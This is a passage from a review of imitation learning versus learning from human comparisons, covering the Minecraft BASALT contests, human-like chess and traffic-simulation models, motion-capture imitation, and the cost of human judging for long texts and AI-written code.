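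The comparison with pairs provides little evidence about human preferences, because no person judged which path in each pair was better. The software treated the recorded path as better, even when the driver had reacted late. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The method's success rate was only 75.9 per cent, about the same as direct imitation's, when it used three earlier versions of each correction instead of five. The researchers tried these settings on the same scenes they used for the final comparison, which may have favoured their method. As in Lu and colleagues' simulator, the other traffic only replayed its recorded movements.

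## Minecraft tasks judged by people

In the MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022, people judged which methods worked better, whereas most of the driving studies used a formula or a simulator. Entrants had to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks and build things from them. None of the tasks had a programmed reward. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed letting entrants train on demonstrations, comparisons or any other human feedback, and having people rank the results in pairs. The contests therefore come close to a direct test of imitation learning against learning from preference comparisons.

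### The tasks and the demonstrations

Each task had a short description in English and, in 2022, a time limit:

- Find a cave and end the game once inside it (3 minutes).
- Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and take a scenic picture of it (5 minutes). The agent's view when it ends the game counts as the picture.
- Build a pen next to a village house and shut two animals of the same kind in it (5 minutes).
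- Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and then show it from all sides (12 minutes).

The rules barred entrants from extracting hidden information from the game, such as whether the agent was in a village, so they couldn't use it to write their own reward.

In 2021 each task had only 40 to 80 demonstrations, according to *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), a paper by that year's winning team. For the far larger 2022 set, 20 paid contractors and a few of the organisers recorded 13,128 attempts, 361 hours in total, with an image and an action 20 times a second (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *BEDD*). The average attempt lasted 99 seconds, which gave a cloned policy nearly 2,000 examples. Milani and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the player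 ended the game deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, and 95 per cent of attempts ended that way.

### How people ranked the agents

The judges in 2022 were 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who had passed a quiz on Minecraft. A judge watched two videos of agents that started from the same place in the same world, then chose the better agent or called a draw. The judge also answered narrower questions, such as which house better matched the village, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice. The organisers used these explanations to spot careless work and threw out 417 answers, leaving 3,049.

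TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, turned the answers into scores. It keeps an estimate $\mu$ of each agent's skill, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every match. Leaving draws and that uncertainty aside, the chance that the first agent beats the second is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

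where $\beta$ reflects how much performance varies from match to match. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each score $x$ using the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores on that task:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-m}{\max(s,\,1)}$$

The minimum of 1 keeps tiny differences from deciding the contest when all the agents behave alike, as they did on the house task in 2021, when nobody made much progress.

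### The 2021 contest

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the rescaled scores of the three winners and of a behaviour-cloning baseline that the organisers had supplied:

| Task | KAIROS (1st) | obsidian (2nd) | NotYourRL (3rd) | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
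| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

KAIROS, the team of Goecks and colleagues, used behavioural cloning only for the agent's movement around the world. Hand-written code controlled the building and the switch from one step to the next. The code relied on a network trained on 81,888 human-labelled images to recognise features such as caves, animals and open ground. KAIROS placed first only because of its score on the waterfall task. It averaged −0.05 on the other three tasks, which would have put it fourth.

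The team obsidian placed second using only imitation learning. Its method, IQ-Learn, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike plain behavioural cloning, it also has the agent practise in the game. The policy had a memory, which helped it stay near a finished waterfall instead of wandering off.

NotYourRL came closest to learning from human comparisons. The team trained a reward model on pairs of clips, but for lack of time it used a program instead of people to choose the better clip in each pair. The program always ranked a person's clip above the agent's, the agent's above one of random play, and a later clip above an earlier one. The reward model predicted these choices more than 80 per cent of the time, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent. The team left it out of the final entry, which learned by imitation alone. A network can learn to tell a person's play from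 an agent's without learning what makes a good animal pen, so this failure is only weak evidence of how well human judgments would have worked.

Shah and colleagues warn that a second round of judging might have ranked the top three differently. None of the three used live human feedback in training.

Goecks and colleagues later measured what the hand-written code contributed. Seven people made 268 comparisons between four kinds of player. For who did the task best, the average TrueSkill scores were 32.6 for people from the demonstration set, 25.5 for KAIROS's winning agent, 24.2 for a version that explored by scripted random movements instead of the cloned policy, and 20.3 for an agent trained by cloning alone. If the team kept the software's default $\beta$ of 4.17, the winning agent would beat the cloned one in about 81 per cent of decided matches and lose to a person in about 88 per cent.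 It would beat the scripted version in only 59 per cent, and that difference could easily be chance. Most of the advantage over cloning therefore came from the code and the image labels, not from the cloned movement.

### The 2022 contest

In the second year, entrants could start from VPT, a large model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. It could already find its way around. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, list 11 entries, together with two expert players, an agent that acted at random and a new baseline that fine-tuned VPT by cloning:

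| Player or entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert players | Human play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts, image recognition and cloned movement | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying from the most similar demonstration | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Cloning with some hand-written rules | 0.06 |
| Baseline | Cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | Imitation with human comparisons | −0.36 |
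| KABasalt (11th) | Aimed for a reward model from comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp's method resembled the previous year's winning method. A fine-tuned VPT model controlled the agent's movement, networks trained on about 26,000 labelled images identified caves, animals and flat ground, and scripts built pillars, walls and doors. GoUp's largest leads over the other entries were on the waterfall and house tasks, while UniTeam did better at finding caves.

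UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most similar to its current one and copied what the player did next. It searched again after 128 steps, or sooner if the two situations became too different. voggite gave more weight to rare but important actions during behavioral cloning. Pouring water, for example, takes up a tiny fraction of a demonstration, and the 2021 baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. The team also wrote rules for what the agent should do after these actions, such as climbing down the mountain to take a picture of the waterfall.

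KAIROS returned with a different method, which was the clearest example in either contest of training on human comparisons. People compared videos of the agent's attempts, and the team used their answers to train a reward model, then trained the policy on both that reward and the demonstrations. The agent did no better than the cloning baseline, scoring slightly higher on the cave and the house and lower on the other two tasks. The overall gap of 0.04 is too small to be meaningful, since eight of the 11 entries lie within 0.23 of each other. KABasalt also planned to learn from preferences, but its main achievement was making VPT work with existing training software, so its score is poor evidence of how well comparisons work.

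No entry scored close to the human players. On this scale, GoUp scored 55 per cent of the way from random play to the better of the two experts, and plain cloning scored 27 per cent of the way. The narrower questions in *BEDD* show that GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as the experts, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures.

### Why the ranking doesn't settle the question

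The contests favored imitation. Every entrant received demonstrations and working code for cloning, and in 2021 only about five teams did more than modify or extend that code. By 2022 entrants had 361 hours of demonstrations but could use at most ten hours of live human feedback across all four tasks. Shah, Wild and colleagues had expected from the start that the winners would use the demonstrations.

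Computing time was also short. The organisers retrained the leading entries for at most four days, or one day per task, and in 2022 they used a single graphics card. These limits suit cloning better than reinforcement learning, which Goecks and colleagues ruled out in 2021, partly because of the time limit.

A later experiment suggests that reinforcement learning would have struggled even with perfect judges. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023), some of them members of KAIROS, trained agents to chop up to four logs from trees. One agent received the true reward of one point per log. Another, SQIL, learned by imitation from 25 demonstrations, with a reward of 1 for each recorded human step and 0 for each of its own. Their own method, DIP-RL, fitted a reward model to pairs of clips in which the human's clip was always treated as better than the agent's. Averaged over training,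 DIP-RL collected about 2.5 times as many logs as the agent with the true reward, and SQIL collected about 2.8 times as many.

The true reward has no labelling errors, so bad judgment can't explain why the agent trained on it did worst. That agent had no demonstrations of how to reach a tree and keep hitting it. The experiment is small, with one training run per method and the same starting place every time. DIP-RL's preferences also came from demonstrations, not from people comparing clips. But if an agent learns so slowly from a perfect reward for chopping wood, a low score for building houses after a day's training is weak evidence that people's comparisons were uninformative.

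The results don't show that imitation alone was enough, because both winning teams wrote much of the agent's behaviour by hand and both cloning baselines finished well behind them. Obsidian's second place in 2021 is the best result for imitation without scripted steps.

### Enough judgments to rank, too few to train

People could evidently judge the finished attempts, since they ranked the experts highest and the random agent lowest, with GoUp clearly ahead of the other entries. But the 3,049 judgments took 273 hours, an average of 16 for each of the 17 agents in the dataset. Judging an entry therefore took more human time than its developers could use to train it.

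The same dataset allows a rare comparison of how long it takes to do a task and to judge it:

| Task | Average demonstration | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | 60 s | 300 s |
| Waterfall | 84 s | 296 s |
| Animal pen | 119 s | 320 s |
| House | 391 s | 375 s |

Players found a cave in a fifth of the time that judges took to compare two attempts. The judges' times include answering extra questions and writing an explanation, so choosing alone would have been quicker, and the players' times exclude any setup between attempts. The trend across tasks is more informative than any single row. Building a house took players more than six times as long as finding a cave, but comparing two attempts took judges only a quarter longer. For something bigger than a house, comparing two attempts might well take less time than making one.

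Demonstrations were also much cheaper than judgments. The organisers set aside $10,000 for the contractors' recordings, about 76 cents per attempt, and spent $14,849 on judging, or $4.87 per answer. Part of the difference came from a planning mistake, since they paid for 15 minutes per judgment but the judges took about five. At the intended $15 an hour, about five minutes of judging would still cost $1.28, compared with 55 cents for the average demonstration at the contractors' rate of $20 an hour.

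At the judges' pace, ten hours of feedback would produce about 117 answers, or 29 for each of the four tasks. Christiano and colleagues needed about 900 to teach a backflip. An entrant who asked about short clips could get 1,800 to 3,000 answers per task in the same ten hours, since each would take three to five seconds. But a few seconds of an agent crossing a field don't show whether it is about to build a house, and a single answer about whole attempts has to cover up to 14,400 steps in each video.

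Training an agent on human comparisons also requires people to judge worse attempts than a final ranking does. Judges called 80 per cent of matches a draw in 2021 and 37 per cent in 2022, even though by then the agents were better and the organisers had changed the pool of judges. A draw between two finished entries helps to rank them because it shows that they are about equally good, but a draw between two failed early attempts gives the agent no direction in which to improve. An agent's first attempts in training are likely to produce even more draws, unless it starts from demonstrations.

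Milani and colleagues hope that others will train reward models on the judgments they collected. Each judgment contains about nine separate answers, and an answer about the fence or the roof is easier to learn from than an overall verdict. However, all the videos show agents and people that had finished learning, so a new policy would still need comparisons of its own attempts.

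## Human-likeness as the goal in chess, traffic simulation and animated characters

The Minecraft judges decided which agent did a task better, but some developers want an agent that behaves as people do, even where people do badly. A chess program for practice should make the mistakes of a player at its supposed level, and the simulated traffic around a self-driving car should include drivers who brake late. Imitation is especially well suited to these cases because records of human behavior define the goal, whereas a demonstration of putting a cup on a shelf shows only one way to get it there.

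Human-likeness also depends on how often an agent chooses each behaviour. Suppose that 70 per cent of drivers stop when the light at a junction turns amber, and the rest drive on. A simulator in which every car stops is wrong, but each clip of it shows a driver doing something normal. A person comparing two clips can say which looks better or more natural, but not how often each should happen. If most people prefer the car that stops, the policy with the highest reward will stop every time. The usual penalty for straying from the starting policy only limits how far training distorts the proportions.

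Behaviour cloning, by contrast, aims at the right proportions. If the policy stops with probability $q$, its average loss at this junction is

$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $q = 0.7$, and rises to 1.39 when $q = 0.99$. In practice, the policy also needs enough data and the right inputs, and its errors can still compound and lead it into situations that nobody recorded.

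### Predicting a chess player's next move

Online chess provides billions of recorded decisions, along with a rating of each player's skill. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used games from Lichess, a free chess site, to train a model called Maia. Maia is based on the design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but was trained to predict people's moves rather than find winning ones. It has nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in a single 100-point band.

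The usual test is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the person played. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched people's moves 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, reached at most 46 per cent, and Maia at most 52.9 per cent.

Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look, which is how chess sites usually create easier opponents, did not make it play more like a person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the version that looked furthest ahead was generally the best at predicting people's moves, even those of fairly weak players. Each version of Maia, by contrast, was best at predicting players near the level it had learned from. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders. A practice opponent should copy its demonstrators' mistakes, although doing so would be a drawback in a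 robot arm.

Later models are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with one model for all skill levels. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
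| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Monroe and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a network that represents each square separately and learns how the squares relate. Squares that are far apart can be closely related, since a bishop can move between opposite corners in one turn. Showing the model the previous seven positions also helped.

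No model can reach 100 per cent move-matching accuracy, because people at the same level play different moves in the same position. If 60 per cent choose one move and 40 per cent another, the best possible accuracy is 60 per cent. A model achieves this by always playing the more popular move, but if the other move is a blunder, the model plays better than the people it imitates. A human-like opponent should therefore choose moves at random according to the predicted probabilities, and move-matching accuracy doesn't test whether those probabilities are right.

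### Adding search and a clock

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a model trained on 91 million games. Besides the next move, it predicts how long a person would think, when they would resign and who will win. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times.

Without search, Allie roughly matched most players but was too weak for experts. It scored only 11 per cent against opponents rated above 2400, where an equal player would score 50. Strong players work out what may happen several moves later, which a network without search doesn't do. Search can add this calculation, but Maia's developers had found that it lowered prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues made the amount of search proportional to the time a person would probably spend on the move, with an average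 of 50 simulated continuations.

In a test on Lichess, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Allie and Maia. With adaptive search, the average gap between Allie's playing strength and its opponents' was 49 rating points, compared with 127 without search and 80 when it searched the same amount on every move. A player who is 49 points stronger should score about 57 per cent, and one who is 127 points stronger about 68 per cent.

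Adaptive search raised Allie's move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and the benefit was among players rated 2300 or above. A small gain in average accuracy can therefore accompany a large change in how well a model plays against experts. The result is also evidence against relying on cloning alone, although the search used only predictions that Allie had learned from human games.

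These models also don't account for the clock. The data for Maia and Maia-3 leave out moves made when a player was short of time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves and trained two similar models, giving only one the players' remaining time. Including the remaining time raised accuracy from 55.5 to 56.2 per cent overall, and from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent when a player had less than 5 per cent of their time left.

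Including the clock as an input made a clearer difference to the models' mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu used Stockfish to measure how much worse each move was than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. People's average loss rose from 60 when they had plenty of time to 136 when they had almost none. The model without the clock played slightly worse than people when they had plenty of time and better than them when they were short of it, where its average loss was 15 lower than theirs. The model with the clock was within about 1.5 of the human figure.

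In positions where players were almost out of time, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, the model with clock time as an input on 11.4 per cent, and the model without it on 9.5 per cent. When the researchers changed the first model's input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent. A model without this input learns an average of calm and hurried play.

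A judge could not detect this error from a single move. The judge would need about 3,350 moves from each player to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a blunder rate of 11.6 per cent from one of 9.5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The judge would also have to recognise the blunders, which people playing at that level often miss.

Even a perfect model of players rated 1500 averages over people with different styles. *Matilda* (2026) reports that earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 percentage points in accuracy by fine-tuning Maia on one player's games, but needed at least 5,000 games from that player. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia was often better. A newer method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. Accuracy may also be a poor measure of style. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Maia-2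 on particular players improved accuracy by only 0.5 per cent on average, and takes this as evidence of the measure's limits. Imitating one author's prose also requires separating personal style from what most people would do.

### Simulated traffic

Developers of self-driving cars need realistic simulated road users to test their cars against. Drivers replayed from recordings seem too aggressive because they never give way, while drivers that follow simple rules tend to be too accommodating. Entrants in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) aim to build simulated road users that fall between these extremes.

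Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds for up to 128 drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They submit 32 versions of each scene, because the same beginning can lead to many plausible futures. The organisers compare these versions with what really happened, using nine measures. Four concern speed and acceleration, three concern distances and collisions between road users, and two concern the edge of the road.

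For each measure, the organisers sort the simulated values into a histogram and find what share falls in the same bin as the recorded value. If a quarter of a car's simulated speeds fall in the bin that contains its recorded speed at step $t$, then $p_t = 0.25$. They combine the $T$ steps as

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

The final score is a weighted average over all measures and scenes, with double weight on collisions and leaving the road.

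In 2023, random movement scored 0.155, continuing at a constant speed and heading scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recordings scored only 0.722, because the histograms pool values from different moments. Montali and colleagues also found that 32 varied futures from one prediction model scored 11 per cent higher than 32 copies of its most likely future. Comparing single clips would miss that difference, since the most likely future may look good.

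Many of the leading entries since then predict each road user's next small movement. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) lists scores of 0.743 to 0.759 for four such models (GUMP, BehaviorGPT, SMART and KiGRAS). SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The four models' scores appear to come from the same version, so learning from recordings gives a clear advantage over SUMO's rules. Later scores are not comparable because the organisers changed the scoring in 2025.

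### Practising close to the recording

Next-step models usually learn by plain cloning, so their small errors can compound. One remedy is to let the model drive during training and teach it to return to the recorded path, but this can teach bad driving when the model chooses a different route from the recorded driver. If the driver turned left and the model goes straight on, the model would learn to steer back towards the left turn from the far side of the junction, even though going straight may have been just as realistic.

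Zhang, Karkus and colleagues solved this in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) with a method called CAT-K. At each step, the method carries out whichever of the model's $K$ most likely actions brings the road user closest to the recording. If the recorded car turns left and turning left is among those actions, the simulated car also turns left, though perhaps a little too wide. The model then learns which action would best bring the car back to the recorded path. With $K = 1$, the car always takes the model's most likely action. If $K$ includes every possible action, the car follows the recording as closely as it can, which amounts to ordinary cloning.

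With this fine-tuning, a version of SMART with 7 million parameters outperformed one with 102 million and took first place in the challenge at the time. The method also reduced collisions by 26 per cent and driving off the road by 34 per cent when applied to a model that plans a car's own path. It needed no new recordings, human judges or reward function.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning was not competitive on realism because a reward for realism was hard to write. Reinforcement learning has since caught up. In a 2025 ranking in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), CAT-K scored 0.7846 and *RLFTSim* (2026), which fine-tunes a traffic model by reinforcement learning, scored 0.7844. The gap is too small to favour either method.

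Simulated drivers can score higher for realism but drive less competently. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained only by self-play scored 0.68 for realism, and adding a little human data raised this to 0.725. A small version of SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving and fine-tuned with CAT-K, scored 0.755, but it collided more and reached its goals less often than the drivers trained with both self-play and human data. Real drivers seldom crash in these recordings, so many of SMART's collisions probably happened because it imitated them imperfectly.

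People's preferences can also conflict with realism. Several entrants in 2023 designed their methods to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues note that this fits what people prefer but removes the distracted drivers and near misses found on real roads. A self-driving car tested in such traffic might look safer than it is. Passengers' preferences are a better guide to how the car should drive than to how the simulated traffic around it should behave.

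The score may encourage entrants to leave out rare accidents. Suppose one driver in 100 crashes in a certain kind of scene, and the collision measure is the share of simulated versions that match the recording. A simulator in which nobody crashes averages 0.99, while one that reproduces the true crash rate averages $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.98$. This happens because the challenge averages probabilities across scenes, whereas the cloning loss averages their logarithms and so favours the true rate.

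### Movement from motion capture

Motion capture records how a person's joints move, but not the forces that move them. A simulated character can't learn from it by plain cloning, because the recordings contain no actions to copy. In *DeepMimic* (2018), Peng, Abbeel and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to find actions that reproduce the recorded movement, including a backflip. In simplified form, the reward at each step is

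$$r_t = \exp\left(-k\,\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the character's pose, $\hat x_t$ is the recorded pose at that moment and $k$ controls how quickly the reward falls as they diverge. An exact match earns 1. Hopper learned its backflip from human comparisons, whereas here a recording of a person defines the movement, although the character still needs a lot of simulated practice.

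Matching a recording moment by moment works well for a single clip, but it is awkward for a character that has to combine many movements. Adversarial Motion Priors, or *AMP* (2021), instead uses a judge like the second network in MGAIL, the driving method. This judge, called a discriminator, gives the character more reward the more its movement resembles the recordings. If $D$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to a movement being human, a common form of reward in adversarial imitation is

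$$r = -\log(1-D)$$

A movement with $D = 0.1$ receives a reward of 0.11, and one with $D = 0.9$ receives 2.3. The discriminator keeps training on the character's new movements as the character improves, so the reward function changes along with the policy.

Training against a discriminator resembles learning from comparisons, because a network scores behaviour and reinforcement learning raises the score. But the discriminator learns from labels recording whether each clip came from a person or the agent. The computer can assign these labels automatically, so nobody has to watch any clips. A similar reward model didn't help NotYourRL's Minecraft agent, but distinguishing people from agents is much closer to what an animator needs for human-like movement.

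A learned judge also has weaknesses. *AMP* acknowledges that adversarial training can be very unstable, and that earlier adversarial methods produced worse movement than direct tracking. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues add that in traffic simulation the discriminator can overfit, and the policy may produce only a few of the behaviours in the data. Any one clip from such a policy can look convincing even though the policy doesn't reproduce the range of human behaviour.

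Developers now use the same ideas for humanoid robots. According to *HAIC* (2026), imitating recorded motion and using adversarial priors both produced natural, robust movement with much less manual reward design. NVIDIA's *SONIC* (2025) trained a controller with up to 42 million parameters to follow 700 hours of motion capture. It improved steadily with more computation and more varied data, and could follow movements outside the training set. Motion-capture equipment is expensive and hard to move, so *MoViC* (2026) uses ordinary single-camera video as the source of movements for a humanoid to copy.

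*OmniXtreme* (2026) describes a trade-off between methods that reproduce individual clips very accurately and methods that cover many different movements, and offers its own approach as a way to do both. Imitation also gives little help to an animator who wants a hero to move more gracefully than anyone in the recordings. Preference comparisons may work better there, because viewers can choose a movement that nobody has performed.

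### Can people tell the difference?

People's impressions of whether an agent seems human are hard to interpret. After playing Allie, many people praised it as human-like, while others complained that it blundered late in the game and took too long when there was only one reasonable move. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues point out that Allie predicted people's moves more accurately late in the game. That doesn't refute the complaint about blunders, because moves may be easier to predict when there are fewer sensible choices. The players also knew they were facing a machine, which may have affected what they noticed.

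In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test. They showed online workers videos of people and agents navigating a video game and collected hundreds of judgements about which looked more human. The workers could not reliably tell the researchers' new agent from a person, but they could tell the older agents from people.

The test could have missed a real difference between the agent and people. If the workers had made 200 judgements of the new agent and their true accuracy were 55 per cent, the test would have detected a difference from chance less than a third of the time. The result shows that the agent was hard to recognise in short videos, but not that it chose routes as often as people do.

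Human judges are also slow and expensive. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) proposes replacing them with learned models, which would let developers test many more clips. Such a model could detect patterns across thousands of clips, but its outputs are only useful if it has learned the differences that matter.

In the largest human-or-machine test, *Human or Not?* (2023), more than 1.5 million people chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or an AI system. They correctly identified human partners 73 per cent of the time and mistook them for machines the rest of the time. Some participants had pretended to be machines, which makes the figure hard to apply to driving or chess. But a reward model trained on such guesses would penalise some genuine human behaviour, whereas imitation learning would treat that behaviour as an example to copy.

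## Judging long texts

A judge of human-likeness can watch a short clip of a player or a car, but someone who compares two summaries of a novel first has to read the novel. With texts, the reading often takes longer than the judgment. Suppose it takes $r$ minutes to read the source material, $w$ minutes to write an answer and $c$ minutes to choose between two answers. If a rater makes $k$ comparisons after each reading, the time per comparison, as a share of the time per demonstration, is

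$$\frac{r/k + c}{r + w}$$

Annotators have to read the source both to write a demonstration and to compare texts, so a long source slows both tasks and reduces the relative speed advantage of comparing. That advantage grows again when an annotator makes several comparisons after reading the source once.

### OpenAI's book summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports how long this work took at OpenAI for short passages and whole books. Raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries. A single comparison, including the reading, took 62 per cent as long as a demonstration. If raters read the passage once and made three comparisons, each comparison would take 36 per cent as long as a demonstration. In practice they were faster,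 at 1.8 minutes per comparison. A whole book took more than 12 hours to read, and its summary took more than an hour to write. If choosing took five minutes, one comparison of book summaries would take 93 per cent as long as a demonstration.

The researchers avoided most of this reading by splitting the task. Software cut each book into about 200 passages, and a model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until a single summary remained, usually after three rounds. At each step it also received summaries of earlier parts of the book. Raters worked on one step at a time. They either wrote a summary or chose between two, using only the text the model had received at that step.

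Training followed the usual sequence of behaviour cloning and then reinforcement learning against a reward model. To compare the two kinds of label, the researchers trained a model with 6 billion parameters to summarise passages near the start of books. With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the model did about as well as with 10,000 demonstrations alone. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than with 20,000 demonstrations alone. Based on the raters' average times, the set with 5,000 of each took about 690 hours of work, and the 10,000 demonstrations took about 1,080.

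Comparisons took less effort to collect here, and in the larger datasets they also improved the model more per label. This weakens the argument used for robot arms, that demonstrations contain far more information than comparisons. Much of the extra information in a written summary is probably one writer's choice of words. The result doesn't show that comparisons could have replaced demonstrations, because the policy had already learned from at least 5,000 demonstrations before the comparisons began.

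For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models'. They agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time on which of two model summaries was better. The largest model did significantly better with reinforcement learning than with cloning alone, though the reinforcement learning version had also trained on much more data. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries were still far worse than the human ones.

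If the books had not been split, each label would have taken over 50 times as long, so the time people spent on 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 books.

### Comparing a day's professional work

Most professional tasks take less reading to judge than a novel and more work to do than a summary. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, collected tasks from experts in 44 occupations, such as preparing legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. Other experts then compared AI models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The experts who supplied the 220 tasks in the public set said each took an average of 404 minutes to do. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes. At typical wages, judging a task cost $86 and doing it cost $361.

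Judging again took less time than doing the task, but it was still slow. Testing one model required nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. Each comparison took over an hour on average, which adds up to about a year of full-time work. Christiano's contractors could have given the 900 answers used to train the backflip in about an hour.

The time spent judging also limits how much a professional gains from using a model. Suppose an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. Ignoring the model's own time, this saves time on average only if the model succeeds in more than $109/404$, or 27 per cent, of cases. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person, and graders preferred it to the professional's 39 per cent of the time. Once the reviews and redone work are counted, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that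 the expert would finish only 1.12 times faster.

Agreement among the experts was modest:

| Work | Time to do it | Time to judge it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a passage | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes | – |
| Professional task | 6.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 70.8% |
| Summary of a book | over 13 hours | over 12 hours | nearly 80% |

The times include reading the source, and each reading yielded one comparison. The 70.8 per cent agreement includes partial credit. Two experts score 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if only one of them chooses a tie. Choosing at random between win and loss would give 50 per cent agreement, and choosing at random among win, loss and tie would give 56 per cent. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa, was therefore only about 0.35 to 0.4.

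The difference in quality between two texts can affect how often raters agree as much as the texts' length does. The book raters compared models of very different quality, whereas many of the comparisons of professional work were close. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's. The table therefore doesn't show that books are easier to judge than professional work.

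People have agreed better on logs of AI agents at work. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared pairs of logs, which contained messages, tool calls and results and had a median length of nine turns. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for logs in which the agent had no suitable tool, which were mostly short, and 0.71 for longer logs of tasks that required complex planning. There were 80 pairs of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. The team had also discarded pairs that were ambiguous according to its model judges, which probably raised agreement on both kinds.

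*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, found that low agreement was usual whenever people rated generated text, not just when it was long, and that only 18 per cent of 135 papers reported agreement at all. *LongEval* (2023) reviewed 162 papers on long summaries (150 words or more) and found that 73 per cent included no human evaluation of those summaries.

### More code than reviewers can read

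Software companies now face this problem every day, because AI systems write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, at a company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. A reviewer approves or rejects one change instead of comparing two, but has the same problem of reading it.

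By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment as before. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

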